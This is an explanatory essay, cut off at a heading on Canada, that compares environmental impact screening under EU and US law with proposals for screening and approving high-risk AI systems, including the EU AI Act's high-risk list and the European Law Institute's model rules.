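# Environmental impact screening as a model for a mandatory go/no-go stage before high-risk AI deployment

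## How environmental impact assessment works and why it was proposed for AI

An environmental impact assessment (EIA) is a study of a proposed project's likely environmental effects, done before the decision on whether the project may proceed. The United States created the procedure by statute in 1969, and governments around the world have since copied it for roads, dams, mines, large pig farms and power stations. In the late 2010s, legal scholars and researchers began to propose a version for AI. Before using crime-prediction software, for instance, a police department would have to study the software's likely effects on the people the department policed.

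Some proposals for AI go beyond requiring a study and call for a go/no-go stage, a mandatory check that can end in a binding decision that a system may not be built or deployed. EIA is a slightly odd model for this, because much of it is a process for gathering information, and the power to refuse a project often comes from other parts of the law.

### The stages, for one power station

Suppose a company wants to build a gas-fired power station outside a town in an EU country. The rules it faces come from the European Union's *Directive 2011/92/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2011), as amended in 2014. (The directive's word for the company is "developer", which there just means the applicant, and has nothing to do with software.)

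The process starts with screening, which decides whether the project needs a full assessment. Any thermal power station with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more needs one automatically, without screening. A 200-megawatt station falls into a second list of projects, for which each country either examines cases one by one or sets its own thresholds, which are measurable limits above which an assessment is automatically required. In a case-by-case screening, the company sends the authority a description of the plant, the site and the likely significant effects. It can also describe features meant to avoid harm, such as quieter fans. The authority normally has 90 days from receiving all this information to decide, and it must publish its main reasons either way.

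If the station needs an assessment, the next stage is scoping, which settles what the assessment has to cover. The company can ask the authority for a scoping opinion, and the authority must consult environmental and local bodies before giving one. For a gas plant, the opinion might focus on air quality, noise and cooling water. England's environmental watchdog, the Office for Environmental Protection, describes both screening and scoping as optional preliminary stages at which a developer can require an opinion from the decision-maker. A company that already expects to need an assessment may simply start one.

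The company then writes the report, so the main evidence about a project comes from the party that wants to build it. The report must describe the project, its likely significant effects, the measures to reduce them and the reasonable alternatives the company studied, and it must include a summary that a lay reader can follow. Competent experts must prepare the report, and the authority must have, or have access to, enough expertise to examine it and ask for more information.

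During consultation, the authority sends the report to the bodies with environmental or local responsibilities and opens it to the public for at least 30 days. If the station could significantly affect a neighbouring country, that country can take part too. People must be able to comment while all options are still open, so a consultation held after the authority has privately made up its mind would not comply.

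The authority then writes a reasoned conclusion on the station's significant effects and decides whether to grant "development consent", the directive's term for the decision that entitles the company to proceed. It can approve the station, approve it with conditions, or refuse it and give the main reasons. Members of the public with a sufficient interest can challenge the outcome before a court or another independent body.

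The last stage is monitoring. If an approved station has significant adverse effects, the country must make sure that the company carries out the measures it promised and must decide how to monitor the effects. The amount of monitoring is supposed to match the size of the project and the seriousness of the harm.

### Screening is one decision and consent is another

Screening determines whether a project must be assessed, while the consent decision determines whether it may go ahead. People writing about AI rules often confuse the two.

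If the authority concludes that the 200-megawatt station is unlikely to have significant effects, it has "screened out" the project. The station can then proceed without an EIA report or EIA consultation, provided it gets any ordinary permission national law requires. The company may still have to submit other environmental documents. The Welsh Government's *Environmental impact assessment (EIA) guidance* gives flood risk assessments and information on the historic environment as examples. Being screened out is the usual outcome for a planning application. According to East Cambridgeshire District Council's *Environmental impact assessments*, the English rules apply to only a small number of applications and are not meant as a barrier to growth.

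A larger station of, say, 400 megawatts would need a full assessment. Even if the report showed real damage to air quality and to a river, the authority could approve the station. The directive requires the authority to take the findings duly into account, but sets no level of harm at which it must refuse. A large station with an alarming assessment can therefore go ahead, while a small one that needed no assessment can be refused permission, for example because it would stand on a flood plain.

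A law could require AI companies to write impact assessments of every dangerous system without ever stopping one from being deployed. A go/no-go stage needs a way to select which systems to examine and someone who can then withhold consent for deployment.

### From an American afterthought to a European directive

The original American bill did not include the impact statement. Senators Henry Jackson and Ted Stevens introduced it in February 1969 to create a research programme on environmental problems and a new advisory council. At a hearing that April, witnesses, chiefly the Indiana University political scientist Lynton Caldwell, urged the committee to add an "action-forcing" mechanism. The House of Representatives then passed a version without one, and a conference committee restored it. The bill became law on January 1, 1970, as the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969 (NEPA), a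 history traced in *National Environmental Policy Act*, a guide from the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS). Spezio (2018), in *The Santa Barbara Oil Spill*, argues that the January 1969 spill off Santa Barbara helped by giving the act's framers a fresh example of what they were worried about.

The US National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA) applies to "major Federal actions significantly affecting the quality of the human environment". Before taking such an action, a federal agency must produce a detailed statement covering its effects, unavoidable harm, alternatives and any irreversible commitment of resources. Issuing a permit or funding a project can count as a federal action, so NEPA can apply to a private power station. The agency is responsible for the statement's contents even if the company drafts it. In Europe, the applicant is responsible for the report and the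 authority examines it. Anyone drafting an AI law would have to choose between these arrangements.

NEPA imposes a procedural duty: an agency must study and disclose the effects of its action, but it remains free to proceed. The Congressional Research Service's *National Environmental Policy Act* (2025) quotes the Supreme Court's summary that NEPA "merely prohibits uninformed—rather than unwise—agency action." This slightly understates the act's force, because opponents of a project can sue over a missing or inadequate statement. ACUS notes that agencies frequently lose these cases, and the court then halts the action until the agency complies. Opponents can therefore use the act to delay a project, which is a real power but not a power to refuse it.

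American states and cities enacted dozens of "little NEPAs". The European Community adopted its own directive in 1985, and the 2011 directive replaced it.

Governments in the United States and the European Union find EIA too slow and are cutting back the procedure that some people want to copy for AI. The White House council that had issued government-wide NEPA regulations for nearly five decades rescinded all of them on April 11, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service. EU member states agreed on a position on faster assessments on September 30, 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Simplification* (2026). The position includes single points of contact, more digital processes and clearer timelines, as The Brussels Times' *EU moves to streamline environmental checks for some projects* (2026) reports. The European Parliament adopted its own position on November 25 by 367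 votes to 268 and has yet to negotiate with the Council, according to Votemap's *Speeding up environmental impact assessments*.

### How the idea reached AI

The early proposals were about government use of algorithms, and much of the discussion started with predictive policing software, which uses past data to forecast where crimes will happen or who will be involved in them. Selbst (2018), in *Disparate Impact in Big Data Policing*, saw two problems. The software could discriminate without anyone intending it, for example by sending more patrols to neighbourhoods where police had made many arrests before. Also, nobody knew how serious the discrimination was, and police departments did not understand what they were buying and had no incentive to find out. The only two rigorous independent evaluations, from Chicago and from Shreveport, Louisiana, found no benefit over traditional policing.

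Selbst turned to NEPA because its impact statements require agencies to produce information about harm that would not otherwise exist. Under the proposal, a police department would have to write an "algorithmic impact statement" before adopting a system. In it, the department would explain the design choices, measure how well the system works, and compare its disparate impact (how much more it burdens some racial groups than others) with that of the reasonable alternatives, including not adopting the technology. The department would not have to explain why an algorithm produces its results, which is a sensible concession because no one could do so for some systems.

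Selbst took the contents of the statement from a NEPA regulation with six requirements and judged that five of them could be carried over directly. The regulation was rescinded in 2025, though the Congressional Research Service still lists alternatives among the things a statement must consider. The public would get two chances to comment, once on the scope of the study and once on a draft. Courts could then review the result. The assessment would have to come before any purchase because, once a department has committed money, it tends to ask how to go ahead rather than whether to.

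The obvious objection was cost, since many American police departments have ten officers or fewer. Selbst replied that the cost is partly intentional, because it could make a small-town department consider whether it needs crime-prediction software at all. The proposal also left room for something like screening, in which a department might avoid the full statement if its system passed a standard set of tests for disparate impact.

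Selbst acknowledged that the impact statement would be mainly procedural and would not necessarily restrain a police department determined to discriminate. He therefore proposed going further than NEPA by having judges review the substance of the department's choice as well as the paperwork. But he conceded that they would have no agreed standard of fairness to apply. River pollution, by contrast, can be checked against measurable limits.

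In April 2018 the AI Now Institute, a research organisation that studies the social effects of AI, extended the idea to public agencies in general. Its report, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), set out a process for any "automated decision system", which would include software that rates teachers or estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending, but not a spell-checker. The term "algorithmic impact assessment" is still used, and means a documented study of an algorithmic system's likely effects on people, modelled in part on EIA.

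The agency itself would assess the system before acquiring it. It would publish its definition of an automated decision system, disclose each system it used or planned to use, assess the likely harms to affected communities and say how it would address them. It would also plan how outside researchers could examine the system once it was running, for instance within six months. The public could comment, and anyone who thought the assessment inadequate could then go to an oversight body or a court. Reisman and colleagues wanted such a challenge to be able to prevent the system's use. Agencies would repeat the process on a regular schedule, perhaps every two years.

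Reisman and colleagues' best example is New Orleans. The data company Palantir gave its analytics platform to the city's police for free, so the deal was less visible to the city council than a purchase would have been. After journalists revealed it in 2018, the mayor's office let the contract lapse. Reisman and colleagues concluded that agencies should assess every system before deployment, however they acquired it. They also thought an assessment might have led the city to reject this one. They may be right, but the case doesn't show that a self-assessment by the same police department would have opposed a free product.

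In both proposals, the default is "go". The agency studies its own system, which then goes into use unless the agency changes its mind or a challenger wins. A footnote in the AI Now report mentions a full consent decision, which reverses this default. Since 2016, one sentence of local law in Santa Clara County, California, has required the Board of Supervisors to explicitly approve new surveillance technology before anyone uses it.

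*Governing Algorithmic Systems with Impact Assessments* (2021) observes that the idea was gaining support in both government and business. The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, has since drafted model rules for algorithms in public administration that include a screening step.

### Power stations, providers and models

Later laws and bills use terms that the 2018 proposals did not have. A high-risk AI system is one that a law subjects to stricter duties because of how it is used. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists such uses, including some in hiring, credit scoring and policing. The provider develops a system or puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work. In predictive policing, the software company is the provider and the police department is the deployer, so both 2018 proposals put the main burden on deployers.

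That makes sense for a tool with one purpose. It works less well for a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A provider trains such a model once, and then a hospital, a bank and a police force may all deploy it for different purposes, so there is no single site or use to assess. Environmental law has a similar problem. According to teaching notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, NEPA applies to specific projects, so a company rolling out a 5G network might face reviews at various points, such as when it builds antennas, without anyone necessarily assessing the whole network.

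Copying EIA would give an AI law a way of sorting systems, a report written before the decision, a period for public comment and a route to court. To make it possible to block a deployment, lawmakers would have to add at least an authority with the power to withhold consent, and probably a substantive standard that a system must meet to be allowed. Environmental law's record can help show which copied parts still work for software and what the added parts should look like.

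## How environmental screening decides which projects need assessment

Environmental law has three ways of choosing which projects to assess. A law can name kinds of project that always need an assessment, such as nuclear power stations. It can set a threshold, so that any pig farm or quarry above a certain size needs one. Or it can have an official judge whether each project's likely harm is serious enough to require one, as in Europe's case-by-case screening and the "referral" stage of Australia's national law.

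Lists and thresholds are quick to apply, and a company can tell in advance whether its project will need assessment. Judging each project individually is slower and harder to predict, but it can catch a small project that would do serious harm because of its location. The EU and the United States both combine the two methods, and some of the worst failures have come from relying too heavily on project size.

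### Europe's two lists

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) explains in its fact sheet *Environmental Impact Assessment* (2024) that the two lists in the European Union directive differ by risk. Projects in Annex I, which are assessed automatically, carry an inherent risk of significant effects, while those in Annex II may or may not.

A few Annex I entries apply at any size, but most come with a number:

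| Type of project | Automatic assessment (Annex I) | Left to each country (Annex II) |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power station | Any size | None |
| Thermal power station | Heat output of 300 megawatts or more | Smaller stations |
| Road | Any motorway; a new four-lane road of 10 km or more | Other roads |
| Airport | Basic runway of 2,100 m or more | Smaller airfields |
| Pig farm | More than 3,000 places for production pigs, or 900 for sows | Smaller intensive farms |
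| Quarry or open-cast mine | More than 25 hectares | Smaller sites |
| Peat extraction | More than 150 hectares | Smaller sites |
| Wind farm | Never | All |

The thresholds are based on things that a company knows at the planning stage and can't easily disguise. For example, counting the places for pigs on a farm is enough to tell whether it needs an assessment, without predicting its pollution. The weakness is that farms with 2,999 and 3,001 pigs fall on different sides of the threshold, even though the larger one is not noticeably worse for a river.

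Annex II is longer and covers projects such as shopping centres, breweries, ski runs, marinas, theme parks and knackers' yards, nearly all without a numerical threshold. It also covers most changes to existing projects that may do significant harm, but an extension that meets an Annex I threshold by itself falls under Annex I. An Annex I project falls under Annex II instead if a company builds it mainly to develop or test a new method and uses it for no more than two years.

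A country can combine case-by-case screening with its own thresholds for Annex II projects. It can set a lower limit below which a project needs neither screening nor assessment, and an upper limit above which assessment is automatic. A country might, for example, exempt single wind turbines, screen farms of up to ten and assess anything larger. Ireland's Department of Housing reads the directive as recognising that member states are best placed to make these choices.

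When making these choices, countries and authorities must take account of the criteria in Annex III. Some of these concern the project itself: the size and design of the whole project, its waste and pollution, the risk of major accidents, and its combined effects with other existing or approved projects. Others concern the location, with particular attention to wetlands, coasts, nature reserves, historic sites, densely populated areas and places that already fail environmental quality standards. A modest factory could therefore need an assessment because the town's air is already polluted.

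The remaining criteria describe the impact. They include the area and number of people affected, the probability, intensity and duration of the harm, whether it is reversible, and whether the company could effectively reduce it.

The authority can exceed its 90-day limit for screening in unusual cases, such as a very complex project, if it explains why in writing and gives a new date. The directive sets no maximum for the extension. The authority's published reasons must refer to the Annex III criteria, whether or not it requires an assessment. This seems a good rule to copy, since a bare statement that the effects are "not significant" would give the neighbours no reasoning to challenge.

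The directive applies only to a "project", which it defines as construction works, other installations or schemes, or other interventions in natural surroundings. The CJEU has interpreted the word broadly. When Belgium passed a law letting nuclear reactors run for about ten more years, the court treated the extension as a project because it necessarily involved major works on the sites. The court has also interpreted the exception for national defence narrowly, so a plan to turn a military airfield at Bolzano, in Italy, into a mainly commercial airport fell under the directive even though military aircraft might continue to use it.

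### The American tiers

In the United States, the federal agency responsible for an action decides whether it needs assessment under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The Council on Environmental Quality, the White House body that oversees the act, sets out the steps in a flow chart, *The NEPA Process* (2026). The agency first determines whether NEPA applies, and often it doesn't. For instance, around 95% of installed solar capacity is on private land, and Zapatka and Landau (2026) note in *NEPA by the Numbers* that the vast majority of solar projects need no federal decision that would trigger a review.

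If NEPA does apply, the agency checks whether the action falls under a categorical exclusion, a class of actions that normally has no significant effect on the environment. Harvard Law School's *Regulatory Tracker* gives routine maintenance as an example. An excluded action needs no further study unless the agency finds "extraordinary circumstances", such as conditions at a particular site that make significant harm more likely.

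If no exclusion applies and the agency cannot rely on an earlier study, it considers whether the action would have reasonably foreseeable significant effects. If so, it must prepare an environmental impact statement, the full study. If not, or if the agency is unsure, it prepares an environmental assessment, which is much less extensive than a European EIA despite the similar name. The assessment leads either to a full statement or to a "finding of no significant impact", which ends the review.

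The American middle tier is a form of screening, a small study that shows whether a larger one is necessary. In Europe, the authority usually has to make that decision from the company's description of the project and its likely effects.

Agencies have more than 2,000 categorical exclusions. In its guidance *Establishing, Revising, Adopting, and Applying Categorical Exclusions* (2026), the Council on Environmental Quality interprets "normally" as "considerably more often than not", so an exclusion can be lawful even if a few of the actions it covers would do serious harm. The check for extraordinary circumstances is supposed to catch those few. To justify a new exclusion, an agency commonly points to past environmental assessments that all ended in findings of no significant impact. This works for actions agencies have carried out hundreds of times, but a new technology has no such record,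 so the agency would have to rely on expert opinion, published research or a comparison with something similar.

An agency can also adopt another agency's exclusion without asking for public comment, and it does not have to notify the public each time it uses that exclusion. An exclusion that Congress writes directly into a statute does not have to meet the "normally no significant effect" test, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Legislative Categorical Exclusions Under the National Environmental Policy Act* (2025).

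Most decisions stop at the lowest tier. The Council on Environmental Quality estimated that about 95% of NEPA reviews were categorical exclusions, under 5% were environmental assessments and under 1% were full impact statements. These are the usual government-wide figures, reported in 2014 by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. They are rough because agencies did not routinely count the two lower tiers. In 2025 the Congressional Research Service still cited the council's estimate for exclusions, by then "over 95%".

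Zapatka and Landau have better data, but only on energy-related actions. They analysed 31,508 reviews, mostly from 2000 to 2025, and found that 91% were categorical exclusions. The share was 96% at the Department of Energy and 87% at the Bureau of Land Management, which manages federal land. Those two agencies account for nearly all the reviews, so the result may not hold for other agencies.

Many exclusions cover administrative tasks or research grants, so a nine-in-ten exclusion rate does not mean that nine out of ten American power plants escape study. A single large project can also matter more than hundreds of those tasks or grants. Among solar projects, those with more generating capacity tended to get more intensive reviews. Zapatka and Landau also warn that counting exclusions cannot show whether agencies applied them properly.

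### What counts as significant

Both systems depend on significance, the legal test of whether a likely effect is serious enough to require assessment. The European directive sets no numerical threshold for significance, and any general threshold would be hard to defend.

Suppose a quarry would destroy four hectares of heath. A surveyor can measure the area, and an ecologist can count the birds that nest there. Whether the loss is significant also depends on how much heath is left in the region, whether anyone could restore it, and how highly the authority values a rare habitat compared with a common one. Officials can settle part of this by measurement, but the last factor is a value judgement, and two competent officials could reasonably disagree about it.

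Annex III lists the factors for the authority to consider but attaches no weights to them. For example, it includes both the probability of an impact and its magnitude, but gives no way to compare a small chance of a disaster with a certainty of minor damage. Setting a threshold, such as 3,000 pigs, also requires judgement, but whoever sets it has to make that judgement earlier, before knowing which river the farm will be next to.

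The research article *Impacts of offshore wind farms* (2026) treats significance as a core part of every phase of EIA, from screening and scoping onwards. If a project goes on to a full assessment, the authority can revisit its initial judgement of significance with much better evidence, but it doesn't do this for projects it screens out.

Because screening involves so much judgement, similar projects can get different treatment in different places. Researchers in Brazil tested this by taking four projects with environmental licences in the state of Minas Gerais and simulating applications for them in three other south-eastern states, using interviews to help work out the likely screening decisions. The states' general approaches were similar, but their threshold criteria varied significantly. The sample was tiny and the decisions were simulated, so the exercise can't show how often real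 authorities disagree. It suggests, though, that replacing case-by-case judgement with thresholds won't produce consistency if every jurisdiction sets its own.

### Why size alone was not enough

Two European court cases set limits on those choices. The earlier case concerned a Dutch law that required an assessment for a new dyke only if it was at least 5 km long and had a cross-section of at least 250 square metres. The town of Sliedrecht adopted a plan to reinforce a dyke along the river Merwede, and nobody assessed the works because they were below those thresholds.

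The plan would have cut off a local contractor, Kraaijeveld, from the navigable waterways its business depended on, so the firm asked a court to annul it. The firm had not complained about the missing assessment, but the Dutch Council of State identified the issue and referred it to the CJEU, which ruled in *Aannemersbedrijf P.K. Kraaijeveld BV e.a. v Gedeputeerde Staten van Zuid-Holland* (1996) (*Kraaijeveld*).

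The firm and the European Commission said that the Dutch had set the threshold so high that no river dyke project reached it. The Dutch government replied that it had taken environmental effects into account and that the exempted projects were harmless. The Commission went further and argued that a country should examine every project individually even if it had set a threshold. The CJEU rejected this because countries would have no reason to set thresholds if they still had to examine every project. The preamble to the current European Union directive takes the same position.

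But the court also held that countries could not set thresholds wherever they liked, since the directive requires an assessment of projects likely to have significant effects because of their "nature, size or location". A country breaks the law if its threshold in practice exempts every project of a certain type, unless all the exempted projects, taken together, are unlikely to have significant effects. The test applies to the whole class of projects that could be expected in the country, so one harmful dyke below the limit would not be enough to make the threshold unlawful.

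*Kraaijeveld* concerned a threshold that allegedly exempted every project from assessment. Three years later, in *Commission of the European Communities v Ireland* (1999), the CJEU ruled on thresholds based only on size. Ireland required an assessment for new forests above 70 hectares, land reclamation above 100 hectares and peat extraction above 50 hectares. Ireland lost even though its peat limit was only a third of the 150 hectares at which EU law now makes an assessment automatic.

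The court reasoned that a small project can do serious damage if it is in a sensitive place or causes substantial or irreversible change. Its main example was planting trees on active blanket bog, a type of wet peatland. The planting permanently destroys the bog and its rare habitats. A few hectares of trees there could do more harm than a much larger plantation on ordinary farmland.

Ireland argued that other laws, such as its habitat protection rules, already covered sensitive sites. The CJEU rejected this argument because the directive did not exempt sites protected by other laws. Ireland also objected that the Commission had not proved any abuse of the thresholds. The court held that the Commission didn't need to, because the defect was in the wording of the Irish rules and a law meant to prevent damage should be open to challenge before damage occurs.

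The court suggested that Ireland use several thresholds, with different sizes for different kinds of project and location. Ireland already had a more careful rule for quarrying. Extracting stone, gravel, sand or clay needed an assessment above 5 hectares, and the local authority could require one for a smaller site if it thought significant effects were likely. A later case about Salzburg airport, summarised in WLR Daily's *Salzburger Flughafen GmbH v Umweltsenat* (2013), established that when a country's threshold is unlawful, the authorities must examine the project individually and then assess it if significant effects are likely.

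### How harmful projects stay below the threshold

Project splitting means dividing one project into parts so that each falls below a threshold. Irish law guarded against this in forestry by adding together any adjacent land that the same applicant had planted in the previous three years. But several developers could still plant next to one another, each keeping within 70 hectares, and in theory cover an entire protected area with trees without a single assessment. The CJEU held that a country using size thresholds must ensure that splitting cannot defeat the purpose of the law.

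Small projects can add up to the same harm even when nobody is trying to avoid assessment. In the Burren, a limestone landscape in County Clare with rare plants and many archaeological remains, a survey found 59 new sites where people had cleared land for pasture. The sites covered 256 hectares in total, an average of just over four hectares each, so each was probably far below the 100-hectare limit. Ireland argued that the loss was not significant because the Burren covers about 30,000 hectares. The court considered similar figures and concluded that the clearances, taken together, were likely to have significant effects. They covered less than 1% of the Burren, but the cleared land had contained limestone pavement, holy wells and ancient field systems, so its area alone could not settle whether the loss was significant.

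Ireland's 50-hectare threshold for assessing peat extraction shows how a threshold can go out of date. Ireland defended the figure as the line between industrial extraction and families cutting turf for their own fires. That may once have been true, but new machinery made small-scale extraction profitable, and by the 1990s a company could run an industrial operation on less than 50 hectares. Small producers' output had risen considerably since 1980, and at least 49 companies were producing peat. Ireland did not deny that none of its peat projects had ever had an assessment.

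A developer can also start below the limit and expand later. At Clonfinane Bog in County Tipperary, which Irish officials had designated as an area of scientific interest, a company began extracting peat in 1994 on less than 50 hectares, so it needed no assessment. By the time anyone raised the question in 1996, the works covered more than 50 hectares. That same year the European Commission approved a grant of 344,000 ecus (the forerunner of the euro) to preserve the bogs at the site. The judgment contains no finding that the company chose its starting size to avoid an assessment, but the bog was damaged either way. A threshold that applies only at the start needs a way to catch later growth.

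Screening misses some harm because the activity causing it doesn't count as a project. The Commission complained that intensive sheep farming was badly degrading 60,000 hectares in the west of Ireland. The court accepted that the growth in sheep numbers could harm the environment, but that part of the case failed because the Commission had not shown that this kind of farming was a "project" under the directive. A farmer who adds a few more sheep each year never submits a plan to screen. Software that changes through frequent small updates may be similarly hard to screen.

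Ireland lowered its thresholds for forestry and peat after the judgment, as Land Portal's *European Communities (Environmental Impact Assessment) (Amendment) Regulations, 2001* (2001) records. In June 2026, 27 years after the ruling, the European Commission announced that it was taking Ireland back to court, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Ireland referred to CJEU over peat-cutting* (2026). The Commission accepted that Ireland had changed its legislation, but said that significant peat-cutting was taking place without planning permission or an assessment, especially on sites below 50 hectares, and that local authorities were not enforcing the law.

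Companies can also avoid an assessment by promising measures to prevent or reduce harm, known as mitigation. Under the European Union directive, an authority can rely on the measures a company describes during screening to decide that significant effects are unlikely. American agencies can do much the same by issuing a "mitigated" finding of no significant impact, where they don't prepare a full statement because of the promised measures.

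There is a good argument for letting a company avoid a full assessment by changing its design to remove the harm. This encourages companies to make the change early and avoids a year of studying damage that will never happen. But the authority has to decide whether the measures will work before anyone has done the study that might show they won't. That risk is small for quieter fans, whose noise an engineer can look up, and much larger for a promise to move a colony of rare newts to another pond.

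In the United States, mitigation can eventually take a whole class of actions out of the middle tier as well, because the Council on Environmental Quality allows agencies to use mitigated findings as evidence for a new categorical exclusion. If the earlier finding depended on working only at a certain time of year, the council sensibly says the exclusion should have the same limit. An agency can also apply an exclusion despite extraordinary circumstances if it modifies the action to avoid the harm.

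Europe's main safeguard is that the public can see what a company promised. An authority that screens out a project must state any measures the company proposed to avoid significant harm. But the directive's duty to make sure that companies carry out their measures applies to consent decisions that follow a full assessment. If the authority screens a project out, enforcement depends on the conditions that national law attaches to an ordinary permit.

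## What could trigger screening of an AI system, and when

AI laws and proposals already use methods similar to the three environmental ones. The EU's AI Act lists uses of AI that count as high-risk, much as the environmental directive lists motorways and nuclear power stations. Canada's federal government scores systems with a questionnaire, a more mechanical form of case-by-case screening. The EU and some American states also set thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model.

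A list of uses and a compute threshold catch different systems. A small program that rejects job applicants is on the EU's list, but training it takes far less compute than any threshold. A huge general-purpose model can exceed the threshold without having a listed use. A go/no-go stage would probably need at least two triggers, and it would also need a rule about when screening happens. A power station exists only as drawings until someone approves it, whereas an AI company can train a model, use it in-house for months, release it and then update it every few weeks.

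### Lists of uses

A system can be high-risk under the AI Act in two ways. The first is as a safety component of a product that already needs an outside safety check under EU law. The European Commission's overview of the law, *AI Act*, gives robot-assisted surgery as an example. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, clarified this category. Software has a safety function if its provider intends it to prevent or reduce risks to the health and safety of people or property. Software that only assists users, automates a task or makes a machine run better does not have a safety function.

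The other way is to have a use listed in Annex III of the act (unrelated to the environmental directive's Annex III). Cabral's *Rethinking the List-Based Approach to High-Risk Systems Under the AI Act* sets out the entries in a table. They fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections. Most entries are quite specific, such as filtering job applications, marking exams, pricing life and health insurance, and deciding which emergency calls get an ambulance first. The list includes credit scoring but not financial fraud detection.

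None of these entries has a size threshold, so a program that filters CVs for a firm with five employees is on the list along with one that filters millions of CVs. This makes sense for harm to individuals, since missing out on a job because of a faulty program is just as bad at a small firm. But it also means the list can't separate a minor deployment from one that affects a whole labour market, whereas the environmental directive separates small pig farms from large ones.

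Classification depends on the intended purpose that the provider specifies, according to the European Commission's *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*. This is a weaker basis than hectares or megawatts, because the company itself writes the purpose in its documentation. Suppose a company sells a program for "ranking documents by relevance" and a recruiter uses it to rank CVs. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, anyone who gives a system a new, high-risk purpose can take on the provider's duties, so the recruiter could have to meet requirements for software that someone else wrote.

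Article 6(3) lets some systems off the list. A system with a listed use escapes the high-risk label if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. This can apply in four situations:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the result.
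- It does preparatory work for one of the listed assessments.

The exemption would presumably cover a program that files job applications by date, but not one that scores the applicants. It never covers a system that profiles individuals.

The provider makes this screening decision. It must document its reasoning before release and register the system in an EU database, and national authorities can ask for the document. The Digital Omnibus kept the registration requirement but shortened the form. Unlike in environmental screening, no authority has to agree before the system goes on sale.

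#### How the list can grow

The European Commission can add a use to Annex III without new legislation, but only if the use falls within the eight existing areas and poses at least as much risk as the uses already listed. It must consider each year whether to change the list. Cabral points out that adding a dangerous use outside these areas would require a full legislative procedure, which is slow and could reopen the whole AI Act to negotiation.

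Cabral would replace the closed list in Annex III with a test that providers carry out themselves. Uses now on the list would count as high-risk unless the provider showed that the Article 6(3) conditions applied, and any other system would be high-risk if it failed the test. Cabral argues that businesses would benefit too, because a company with a long development cycle could run the test early instead of waiting to see whether lawmakers extended the list.

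An obvious objection is that this gives providers more power. Cabral replies that the presumption would preserve today's level of protection and that cooperation and enforcement would deal with the rest. The first reply is convincing for uses already on the list, but for new uses the scheme would depend on a company volunteering for stricter rules. Cabral's test would be a good trigger if an authority applied it, as in Europe's case-by-case environmental screening.

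#### The list is not yet in force

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The delay covers both the classification rules and the duties that follow from them, so the EU's main form of AI screening has not started.

The official reasons include late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026) records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, and were still developing the others.

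Opinions differ on whether the list is too broad or too narrow. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) describe the high-risk category as limited and proportionate. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems. Raposo also considers the omnibus changes more cosmetic than real and says they only give Brussels more time.

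The new dates also give companies a reason to release early. A company that lawfully puts a CV-ranking program on the market in November 2027 can go on selling that design in 2029 without meeting the high-risk requirements, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design.

### Questionnaires that produce a score

The European Law Institute's *Model Rules on Impact Assessment of Algorithmic Decision-Making Systems* (2022) follow the environmental model much more closely than the AI Act does, and they cite the environmental directive as a source for the screening stage. They are a template for legislation on systems that public authorities use.

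Under the template, systems in Annex 1 always need an assessment, and some of them automatically count as high-risk. Systems in Annex 2 need neither screening nor assessment. An authority that wants to use any other system must screen it with the questionnaire in Annex 3.

The Institute left Annexes 1 and 2 blank because it considered their contents a political choice. It suggested facial recognition, social security decisions and some predictive policing for Annex 1, and spell-checkers and antivirus software for Annex 2. It also gave "common chatbots" as an example of an obviously low-risk system. That was reasonable for the help-desk chatbots of the time, but OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year. A government that had copied the example into law might have exempted every chatbot since.

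Most questions in Annex 3 are multiple choice, and the answers raise or lower a risk score. In the sample questions, a secret algorithm scores at least 1. A decision scores 0 if its effects are easy to reverse and 3 or more if they are irreversible. Consulting the affected communities about the authority's definition of fairness subtracts 1 point.

The total determines what happens next. A low-risk system needs no assessment. A system with "substantial" risk needs an impact assessment report, which the authority writes itself. A high-risk system needs the report, an audit by an independent expert board and a public consultation of at least 30 days. The experts can examine the source code and training data and test the system. Whatever the result, the authority must publish its answers to the questionnaire within two weeks, and they go into a public register. Anyone who suspects that an authority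 has understated a risk can therefore check its answers.

The authority must also reconsider the risk level after writing the report. A system that looked moderately risky at screening can then move up to the full procedure. This doesn't catch a system that got a low score by mistake, because nobody writes a report on it.

The Institute did not assign final weights to the questions because, it said, it lacked the technical expertise and political legitimacy to do so. Deciding whether an effect is significant requires a value judgement, even with a score. Someone still has to decide how many points of secrecy equal one point of irreversible harm, and the resulting number can make the answer look more objective than it is.

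The Institute wanted a large reduction in the score if another authority had already assessed the same system, but its sample weight of 10 points seems wrong. Suppose a benefits office wants software that picks out claims to investigate. The algorithm is secret (1 point), a wrongly stopped benefit is difficult to reverse (2 points), and the office has consulted claimants (minus 1), so the score is 2. If a neighbouring office has already assessed the software for a comparable purpose, the score falls to minus 8.

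A widely used system would score lower because it is expected to hold fewer surprises. But the Institute also warns in its comments that replacing many separate decisions with a few centralised systems increases the damage when one of them fails. The tenth office to adopt a program adds to that danger, yet it would score lower than the first. Environmental screening handles this better because it counts combined effects against a project.

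The model rules are also purely procedural. The Institute states that an impact assessment "is not a licensing procedure". A supervisory authority could stop the use of a system that had no proper assessment, or ask a court to do so, but it could not overrule an office that had properly assessed a system, found serious harm and decided to go ahead anyway.

#### Canada's version

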